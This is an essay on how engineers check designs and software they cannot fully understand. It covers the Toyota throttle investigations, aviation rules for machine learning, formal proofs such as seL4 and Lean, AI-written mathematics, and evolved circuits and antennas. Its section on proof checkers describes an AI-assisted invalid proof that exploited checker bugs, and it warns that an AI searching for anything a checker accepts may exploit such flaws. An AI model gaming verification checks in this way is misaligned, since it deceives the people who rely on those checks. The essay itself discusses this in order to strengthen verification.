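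The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA to find out whether electronics could cause unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* sorted possible causes into nine areas, including the throttle, the pedal and cruise control. NASA engineers studied more than 280,000 lines of code and, with NHTSA, exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see whether it could make them speed up, according to an official statement reprinted by Lexus Enthusiast (2011).

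The U.S. Department of Transportation announced in February 2011 that the two agencies had found no electronic cause of dangerous acceleration, and no mechanical cause other than sticking or trapped pedals. Michael Kirsch, the NASA engineer who led the study, said his team had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. As IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* recounts, the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, went further, declaring that there was no electronic cause, "Period". NASA's report did not support so strong a claim, because its engineers thought the system too complex for anyone to prove that it could not cause unintended acceleration. They wrote that the lack of proof of an electronic cause did not vindicate the system.

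Two years later, a jury in Oklahoma heard a different account. In September 2007, Jean Bookout had crashed her 2005 Toyota Camry, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, had died. According to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013), the trial was the first of several hundred such cases in which a jury heard extensive expert testimony on the car's software. Lawyers suing Toyota had hired one of the experts, Michael Barr. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) describes how he led seven engineers in a review of the source code that began in January 2012.

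Barr's explanation centred on one part of the software, which the court called Task X to protect Toyota's secrets. The engine computer ran many tasks in turn and kept a record in memory of which to run. If an error changed a single bit of that record, the computer could stop running Task X while the other tasks continued. Task X set the throttle's position and monitored the pedal. If it stopped, the throttle could stay open while the engine kept receiving fuel and sparks, whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

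The team also found six kinds of software defect that could corrupt memory in this way, such as a calculation writing past the end of its allotted space. Engineers then deliberately stopped Task X in a running Camry and confirmed that the driver lost control of the throttle. Barr said, in comments quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), that his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for and missed. He testified that NASA had wrongly believed the main processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct such errors. Anyone who believed this would have had little reason to worry about a single changed bit, however carefully they read the code.

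The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The two sides settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

### Why the cause remains disputed

Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Her side cited 150 feet of skid marks as evidence that she had been braking, according to slides on the case by Koopman (2014), the other software expert who testified for her. Heath Raftery, an engineer who read much of the trial transcript, found Barr's case that the code was poor very convincing. But in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (2013), he called the skid marks "very confusing data" and thought the lawyers had muddled the difference between the parking brake and the ordinary brake.

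The car also had a safety mechanism that might have prevented the crash. A writer in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, who relied on trial documents and had not seen the code, describes a second processor that compared the brake's state with what the main processor reported. If Task X had stopped and the driver then pressed or released the brake, this processor would have cut the throttle to idle in about a fifth of a second. In the plaintiffs' vehicle tests, however, when Task X stopped while the brake was already down, the driver had to take their foot completely off it before the acceleration ended, which a frightened driver is unlikely to do. Barr's explanation is possible, but it depends on when the task stopped and what Bookout did with the brake.

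Nobody could check this afterwards, because the corrupted memory would have been lost when the computer lost power. The vehicle tests showed what would happen if Task X stopped, but not that it had stopped in Bookout's car or which defect had stopped it. Large programs usually contain defects, and the ones Barr found were evidence about the crash only to the extent that they could cause this behaviour often enough to rival driver error as an explanation. The jury had to decide which explanation was more likely, but an engineer would want stronger evidence before saying the fault had been found.

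The Volkswagen researchers were in a better position because road tests had already shown that the failure was real. Toyota's investigators had reports of a rare failure that they could not reproduce naturally. By reading the code, they found a credible mechanism for it. They also found that one task's failure could disable much of the system, which was a reason to redesign it whether or not such a failure had caused this crash.

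Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because they can't repeat either inspection. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the official study, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how the agencies reached their conclusions. Barr doubted that anyone could find his report, which runs to more than 750 pages, outside the court system.

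### Why coverage fails for neural networks

Toyota's engineers wrote their program line by line, so an inspector could at least look for the lines that caused a failure. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop that repeats the same arithmetic for every unit. Its main decision is whether a unit's total is negative. One photograph usually produces thousands of totals, both negative and positive, so a single test can run the whole loop and reach both outcomes. Because that decision has only one condition, the same test also satisfies MC/DC.

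An engineer can replace the weights of a network that recognises runways with weights for recognising birds without changing the code or its coverage. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test can give 100% coverage of a network. They add that people can't interpret individual weights, which limits how far developers can trace requirements to the parts that fulfil them.

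One way to start is with software whose failure matters little. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics maker, proposed a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. The FAA and Collins agreed on evidence for this case, including the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results. The software is level D, and DO-178C requires no structural coverage for any software at that level.

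### What regulators propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing broader rules. Its central idea is learning assurance, which means planned steps to find and correct errors in the way a system learns, with enough evidence that it meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what this involves:

- Developers document where the training data came from, and check that the labels are right and that the data covers the conditions the system will meet.
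- They keep records that connect each version of the model to its data and training runs.
- They test the model on separate data and give a quantified limit on how much worse it may do on new inputs.
- They show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft has not degraded its behaviour.

These records could reveal, for example, that a runway detector was trained without any photographs taken at night, but not which features of the photographs it had learned to use. EASA therefore also asks for explainability in its guidance. Pilots need enough information to interpret an output in time to act on it, while developers and certifiers need enough to trace and justify the model's behaviour. Possible methods include heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected an output. Where developers can't get a full view of the model's logic, EASA expects additional safety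 measures, so a level 4 account is not a condition of approval.

These rules are not yet final. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its technical guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The formal proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to public comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from components at levels A and B.

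The aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first version to level C and below, and to models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. Developers would set requirements for the data and the learning process, and treat the model and the code that prepares its inputs as a single unit. The committee calls its approach performance-based, so the case for a model's safety would rest heavily on measured error rates, which have the same statistical limits as other outside tests. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

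Carmakers already have a published but less specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full international standard. It covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, designs that limit the effects of failures, and the evidence needed to argue that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't go into the details of deep neural networks. The British standards body BSI has published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), which applies the framework to a system that detects objects around a car.

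## Can a machine-checked proof replace understanding?

Test coverage, the main internal evidence in aircraft certification, shows which code the tests ran but not what the code does with other inputs. A formal proof covers every input. If a program has checked the proof, an engineer may be able to rely on it without reading it or understanding the design.

An answer is often much easier to check than to find. Someone splitting 8,051 into two smaller factors may have to try 23 primes, from 2 up to 83, but anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication without knowing where it came from. The two factors are a certificate, a record that a simple program can check without repeating the search.

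A formal proof certifies a theorem through steps that each apply a fixed rule of logic. A small program inside a proof assistant such as Lean checks the steps one by one. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years to write. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Checking is much faster than writing. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker gets through Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

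### Why access to a program is not enough

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no tool can read every possible program and always decide correctly whether it meets its specification. Such a tool would make verification simpler, because nobody would have to supply a proof. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

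No tool can determine, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly. If one could, an engineer could use it to find out whether any program P finishes. The engineer would write a new program that runs P and then sorts a list by a standard method. The new program sorts every list correctly if P finishes, and never starts sorting if P runs forever, so the tool's result for the new program would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing's work in 1936 established that no tool can determine this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the tool on its own code and then does the opposite of the result.

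The tool in this argument already has the complete text of every program, so more access would not help. But the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they have written with a proof in mind. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, which a tool could in principle search, but there are usually far too many. With a certificate, whoever supplies the proof does the hard work of finding it, and the user only has to check it.

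### A verified operating system kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the memory and hardware. A bug in it can do arbitrary damage, because nothing protects the machine from its own kernel. In July 2009, a team in Sydney completed a formal proof that seL4's C code meets its specification.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that the proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The first is an abstract specification that defines what each operation must do. The second is a more detailed specification, which a tool translates from a working prototype, and it also defines the algorithms. The third is the C code. The researchers proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows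 only what the abstract one allows.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which nine went into general tools and libraries. In the proof's larger stage, which linked the two specifications, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants. Testing and student projects had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, such as checking for the wrong value when testing whether any device interrupt was pending.

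seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the engineers took to be correct without proof. They also assumed that the hardware works as their model predicts and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. A separate proof that the kernel keeps data confidential doesn't cover leaks through timing. The developers no longer have to trust the compiler on processors where a later proof covers the binary code.

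Someone using seL4 can rely on the proof without knowing any of the invariants, but its developers needed a great deal of level 3 knowledge to produce it. They also rearranged the code to make the proof easier.

### The old dispute over program proofs

In 1979, thirty years before the seL4 proof, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was "bound to fail". In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. They explain the proof to colleagues, send it to referees, restate it in their own terms and use it in other fields. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

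De Millo and colleagues thought no such process could take place for proofs about programs, because the proofs were so long and tedious that they "cannot really be read". People would have to accept them blindly or not at all. De Millo and colleagues also objected that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that nobody would read long proofs about programs, and it was largely right. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the original proof would fill 3,500 pages. But a machine can check every step without anybody reading them. In one of the paper's own examples, an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. People settled on the American result only after a third group had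 reached it too. If both groups had written formal proofs, a checker would have found the invalid step.

Formal proofs have also become more social than De Millo and colleagues expected. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib, and anyone can use its nearly 300,000 theorems in a new proof. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians can use Lean to work with people they have never met. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan had already argued in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009) that formal verification could support this kind of collaboration. De Millo and colleagues' 1979 argument is stronger when applied to what people learn from proofs. They quote the mathematician Yuri Manin's view that a good proof makes us wiser, which even a correct proof can't do if nobody reads it.

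The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He argued that a proof concerns a mathematical model of a program, whereas the program people use runs on a physical machine. Logic alone can't establish how that machine will behave, so the computer can fail even if the proof is flawless.

Better proof checking cannot show that a proof's assumptions hold on the physical machine. seL4's developers accept this limit, and give the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory. They reply that tests don't protect against cosmic rays either, and that a proof reduces what people must trust from thousands of lines of code to a short list of assumptions. Engineers can then investigate those assumptions by other means. Intel's engineers, for example, used simulation to check the assumptions behind their Core i7 proofs.

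### AI-written mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model with results on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

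None of the three had Lean code, and a sign error is the sort of mistake that a proof checker catches. But this was a single error, and more than half the manuscripts had no Lean code, so finding it among those without it is very weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. The better reason to trust the papers with code is that a checker examines every step.

That reason applies only to the theorem in the code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a more limited corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume it did.

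Checking a proof independently can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could run the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded to AI-written papers by asking authors to show that they understand their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how. The 2027 list has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

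Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the main ideas and difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This could exclude correct results, including some by authors who understand their work but present it badly. The organisers, who call the rules an experiment, accept that risk because they want the conference to be a place where researchers can question one another, much as in the process De Millo and colleagues described.

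### What a person still has to check

A person who relies on a machine-checked proof still needs to know that the formal statement means what its author intended, that the proof's assumptions hold, and that the checker never accepts an invalid proof.

Suppose an engineer specifies a sorting routine by requiring only that each item in the output is no larger than the next. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. The proof takes one line, and a sound checker accepts it. Running the routine once on the list 3, 1, 2 would expose the mistake.

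The specification must also require each value to appear as many times in the output as in the input. If it only required the output to contain the same values, a routine could return 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3, losing one of the threes. With the stricter requirement, only 1, 3, 3 is acceptable.

Xena gives an example of the opposite mistake. A natural way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An attempt to prove it would fail, which might alert the author. The faulty sorting specification is more dangerous because it is too easy to meet, so the proof succeeds and nothing seems wrong.

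Reading a theorem's formal statement can be a large task. Axiom, an AI company, has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If a definition had left out a group by mistake, the theorem would probably have been false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that let in too many groups could have made the theorem easier to prove.

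Engineers can check a specification by proving further properties of it. The seL4 team proved that its abstract specification prevents programs from changing data they have no permission to change. This property is closer to what users want from a kernel than a description of each operation is. The proof took only about seven person-months because the researchers could work with the specification instead of the code.

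Engineers also need to check a proof's assumptions. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, warns that a Lean proof may pass the checker only because of added axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. A person or a program can look for these in the file, but only someone who knows the actual machine can check seL4's assumption about attached devices, and they must check it again whenever someone adds a device.

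The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean and a week-old version of Nanoda, a separate checker, both accepted it. The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the Lean bug.

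Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own checker. Soon afterwards, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's checker, and that Nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. The mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, but they show that a second checker can help.

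Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude, under close human supervision, wrote one of them and proved that it can't accept a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. Lean's official checker then checked that proof. Bugs could remain in the software that turns the new checker into a running program, so the developers also made a version in another programming language.

The seL4 developers think their assumptions about the machine are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof checker is. That is plausible for proofs people write in good faith. But an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept may be more likely to find bugs in the checker.

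### Why a proof gives little help with repairs

A certificate shows that one design meets one specification. If an engineer changes either, the certificate may no longer apply. For example, a proof might follow the 8-bit adder's carry from cell to cell. If an engineer replaces that chain with a faster circuit, the proof fails even though every sum stays the same. An old proof's failure on a new design therefore doesn't show that the design is wrong.

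The effort a new proof takes depends on how many invariants the change affects. Klein and colleagues found that small optimisations to seL4, each about a day's work, took two or three days to verify. Another change let a program answer a message using a temporary permission that the kernel deleted after one use. It affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions about permissions throughout the kernel. Re-verifying the kernel took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

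Verification also made some changes easier. An automatic check after each change showed the team which parts of the proof they had to redo. In one case, engineers used a known invariant to shorten an optimisation from about 20 lines to one. Klein and colleagues point out that a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which are otherwise a common reason to change code.

The seL4 engineers worked out the invariants and knew what they were for. Someone who inherits a machine-written proof of several million lines may have just as many facts about the design without knowing which ones matter. After a change, the checker can identify the steps that fail, but the engineer still has to work out whether to fix the design, the specification or the proof.

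## How were designs checked that their makers could not explain?

Some designs come from an automatic search, so nobody planned how they would work. Engineers have dealt with such designs since the 1990s, when researchers began to create circuits with evolutionary algorithms. These programs start with a set of random designs and score each one on how well it does the job. They then make the next set by copying and combining the better designs, with small random changes. The user has to supply a way to score the designs but doesn't need to understand how they work.

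### A circuit that told two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used this method to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, whose cells a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. He used a 10 by 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to output a steady high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and a steady low voltage for the other.

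A designer would normally tell the tones apart by timing the input against a clock, but Thompson provided no clock. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second to repeat. Many people thought 100 such cells could not do the job.

The computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. At first, the search got stuck on useless circuits that copied their input to their output, because small effects in the measuring equipment gave them a good enough score. Thompson adjusted the scoring formula to give these circuits zero. With 50 candidates in each generation, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, and the final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

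Thompson had a complete record of the circuit's wiring. By tracing every path that led to the output, he eliminated about half of the cells and wires. He then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, to see which made a difference, and found that the circuit needed only 32 cells. A few of these had no path to the output. Two signals passed through one such cell on their way elsewhere, but the cell's own result went nowhere. Fixing that result still severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. His level 2 knowledge covered every intended connection but not every connection that mattered.

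The circuit's behaviour also depended on temperature. During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within five degrees of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output began to waver for the 10 kHz tone. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, it wavered for the 1 kHz tone.

Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. A different member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Those generations amount to about seven hours of testing at five seconds per candidate. This repair was at level 0 because the algorithm used only scores and nobody had to find out what had gone wrong. But a manufacturer would have to test every copy of such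 a circuit separately, and perhaps retune it, because no two chips are exactly alike.

### What months of analysis revealed

Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* recounts that Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell spent months investigating the circuit and called the way it worked "bizarre". They found that it responded to how long the input stayed high in each cycle, which is 500 microseconds for the slower tone and 50 for the faster one. The output settled on the right value within 0.2 microseconds of the input going low.

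The circuit appeared to do nothing while the input was high, and its power consumption fell to the resting level. Thompson and Layzell measured signals in each of its feedback loops and found no activity. A detector they built on the chip to catch extremely short pulses found none either. Yet when the input went low, the circuit's behaviour depended on how long the input had been high.

Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate small chips, but neither version worked. The timing therefore depended on some physical property of the original chip that a logic diagram doesn't show. They suspected that a stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but could not confirm this.

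They could explain most of the rest. After the input goes low, one part of the circuit briefly oscillates in one of two ways, depending on how long the input was high. The other parts turn this difference into a steady output. Those parts rely on precise delays in a few wires, and the apparently unconnected cells lie along or next to those wires. Changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

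The most useful finding for an engineer was that the input tone resets the circuit's gates in every cycle. Whenever the input goes high, it breaks the feedback loops in two of the circuit's three parts, and the gates there settle into fixed values within 20 billionths of a second. The loop in the third part stays closed but holds the output steady. Without this reset, the circuit might have worked for weeks and then changed its behaviour, like the turnstile that counts its inputs, and five-second tests would never have shown it. Because of the reset, Thompson and Layzell concluded that such long-term failures were very unlikely. The reset is a level 3 fact, about internal states, and they could establish it without knowing how the circuit measured time. It does not rule out long-term failures completely, because the unidentified effect evidently continues while the gates are still.

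### An evolved antenna in space

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, three small satellites launched on 22 March 2006, carried an antenna that also came from an evolutionary algorithm. It was a single wire bent at odd angles, a shape a human designer would have been unlikely to draw. Engineers could check it much more easily than Thompson's circuit because they had an exact specification and a good way to measure whether the antenna met it.

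Linden, Hornby and colleagues list the original requirements for the antenna. Its signal between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical had to be at least as strong, in every compass direction, as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally all round. The antenna had to reflect less than 1% of the power at the transmitting frequency and less than 4% at the receiving frequency. It also had to weigh under 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

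The algorithm scored candidate designs in a simulator that computed the signal at five-degree steps. The engineers then built the best designs and measured them in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. A bent wire has no memory or program, so no hidden count can make it behave differently after the test. It is also only a few wavelengths across, which limits how sharply its signal can vary with direction, so the engineers could trust measurements at a limited number of angles. As with the turnstile, level 1 knowledge made the outside tests much more informative.

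While the first antenna was undergoing flight tests, NASA moved the satellites to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a usable signal within 40 degrees of the vertical. The original design could not provide one because the signals from its four identical, symmetrically arranged arms cancelled directly overhead. The engineers understood this and switched the search to single-arm designs. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been difficult to make accurately, and revised the scoring formula.

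Within a month of the change, the team had designed, built and tested two new antennas, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, and NASA approved one of them for the mission. The engineers had to understand why a whole class of shapes would fail, or they might have spent the month searching among four-armed designs. They did not have to work out which bend in the old wire to alter.

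The evolved antenna was also more efficient than a contractor's conventional design. On a model of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each type achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. According to a bibliographic note on *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011), the algorithm randomly altered designs to imitate manufacturing errors and judged each by its worst result, so a design that worked only if its wire was bent perfectly would have scored badly.

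### Radio chips with random-looking shapes

Chips for very high radio frequencies contain metal structures that guide signals between transistors and antennas. Designers usually adjust the dimensions of a familiar shape, but inverse design searches for a shape that produces the required behaviour. If a surface is divided into 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or empty, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) possible shapes, few of which look like anything in a textbook.

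The specification for such a structure is a table of numbers called scattering parameters. For each pair of connections and each frequency, they give how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at the other, and how far its phase has shifted. An electromagnetic simulator can calculate these numbers for any shape from the laws of physics, but it is too slow to run on every candidate in a large search.

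A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University solved this by training a neural network to predict a shape's scattering parameters. In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), the researchers used the network to search for the output structure of a power amplifier, then built the chip. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, an unusually wide range, with a maximum output between about 47 and 89 milliwatts. Between 16% and 24.7% of the power it drew became additional signal power. The researchers also transmitted data through it at several gigabits per second, which tested the transistors and the metal structure together.

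In a December 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras extended the method to structures with several connections, including ones that radiate like antennas, and designed them together with the surrounding circuits. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said of the resulting shapes, as quoted by MathWorks.

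People cannot explain these shapes part by part. In a conventional design, an engineer can point to a piece of metal and say that it stores energy or joins two signals. In one of these shapes, the whole pattern may contribute to every number in the table. But the physics is well known, and a simulator can show the current anywhere in the metal and predict the effect of removing a square. Thompson and Layzell had no such simulator. They could not identify the physical effect that explained how their circuit worked, so they could not calculate how it would behave on another chip.

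The neural network that speeds up the search may predict badly for shapes unlike those it was trained on, and a search for high scores will tend to find shapes whose performance the network overestimates. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that many of the algorithm's designs did not work, and Sengupta said that human designers still had to correct its mistakes. Engineers can catch bad predictions by running the slow simulator on the few best candidates before building anything. They can then check the simulator by measuring the finished chip.

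Sengupta's group has since begun to automate more of the process. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* describes a project with a grant of nearly $10 million, announced in August 2025. The project includes three other universities, as well as companies including the design-software maker Cadence. Sengupta calls today's wireless chips "fundamentally handcrafted". Their design is harder to automate than that of computer chips because many physical effects overlap and the chips must work in uncontrolled surroundings.

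Other researchers have used inverse design on simpler structures. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes a power splitter, which divides one signal into several. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* reports three surfaces with different purposes, including one that filters radio waves and one that absorbs them. The researchers found all three with the same learned model, then built them.

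### Digital circuits found by search

The gates in a digital chip are amplifiers whose voltages take time to settle. In clocked logic, the circuit stores a result only at each tick of a clock, after the voltages have settled at 0 or 1. Designers can then ignore almost everything that happens between ticks. Thompson's first circuit didn't work this way, so engineers couldn't predict its behaviour from a logic diagram.

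In a later experiment, Thompson and Layzell gave the evolving circuit a 6 MHz clock, which it could use or ignore, and tested candidates under a range of conditions. The resulting circuit used the clock, and Gordon and Bentley report that a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly. Its internal signals were unlike those in a human design, but an engineer could analyse it with ordinary digital tools, without first explaining the physics of one particular chip.

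Search programs for digital circuits can also start from designs that are certain to be correct. In 2021, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA presented PrefixRL, which designs fast adders by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries actions and receives scores. It relies on a mathematical fact about carries. A block of columns in a sum may generate a carry by itself (G = 1), or pass on a carry that arrives from the right (P = 1). If a higher block H stands next to a lower block L, the combined block has

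G = G_H or (P_H and G_L)

P = P_H and P_L

Three adjacent blocks give the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. A designer can therefore group an adder's columns in any way that keeps them in order, and every carry will still be right. Combining 64 columns one by one takes 63 steps, one after another. Combining them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, takes only six rounds but needs more circuitry to supply all the carries.

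PrefixRL changes how an adder groups its calculations, one step at a time, and a fixed procedure restores any steps needed to keep the circuit a valid adder. A synthesis tool then measures the circuit's size and speed. PrefixRL's best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one of the same speed from a standard design tool. NVIDIA says its Hopper graphics processor contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

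The engineers have a level 4 account of why every circuit in this search adds correctly, so they don't have to test all 2¹²⁸ input pairs. Equivalence checking, which works well on adders with matching carries, can separately prove that the finished gates are correct. The engineers may not know why one grouping turns out smaller than another, but they can measure the size of each.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to code and keeps those that score well. Google applied it to an arithmetic circuit in its TPU, a chip for running neural networks, and AlphaEvolve found a short rewrite of the register-transfer code that removed unnecessary bits. Google required verification that the new circuit did the same job as the old one, and the chip's designers confirmed the change. Google did not specify in its announcement whether the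 verification included a formal proof. Synthesis tools later in the process independently found the same saving. The change was easy to understand as well as to verify, since an engineer could read it and see why the bits were unnecessary.

A processor designed in China was much harder to check. In 2023 Shuyao Cheng and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described a program that had generated the processor's design in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The program splits each output's behaviour by the value of one input bit at a time, and splits a branch again if the sampled examples in it have different outputs. If they all have the same output, it can guess that the whole branch does. The group had the chip manufactured, and it ran the Linux operating system about as fast as Intel's 80486SX, a processor from 1991.

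This method can miss a rare exception in a branch where every example agrees. Cheng and colleagues wanted an accuracy above 99.99999999999%, or less than one error in 10¹³. A processor that runs at 300 million cycles a second and makes one error in 10¹³ cycles would still make a mistake about every nine hours. Supporting that accuracy at 95% confidence by random testing alone would take 3 × 10¹³ tests without an error. Even then, the tests would probably miss a fault that occurs only for one particular pair of 32-bit numbers, because random inputs produce that pair about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ trials.

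Running Linux is a demanding test, but passing it does not prove that a processor is correct, and the group did not present a formal proof of the whole processor. Such a proof should be possible in principle, because the chip uses RISC-V, a public set of processor instructions with an official formal specification. Engineers could try to prove that the generated circuit follows that specification. In 2025 the group reported a successor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, that can work on several instructions at once. It was about 380 times as fast as the first processor and comparable to the ARM Cortex-A53, a human design from 2012. Working on several instructions at once makes a proof more desirable but also more difficult, because overlapping instructions can interfere with one another.

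### Why some of these designs were easier to check

These cases differed less in how strange the designs looked than in what engineers could use to check them.

| Design | Specification | Simulator | What the checks had to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's first circuit | Exact for two tones | None that reproduced it | Two tones, plus temperature and differences between chips |
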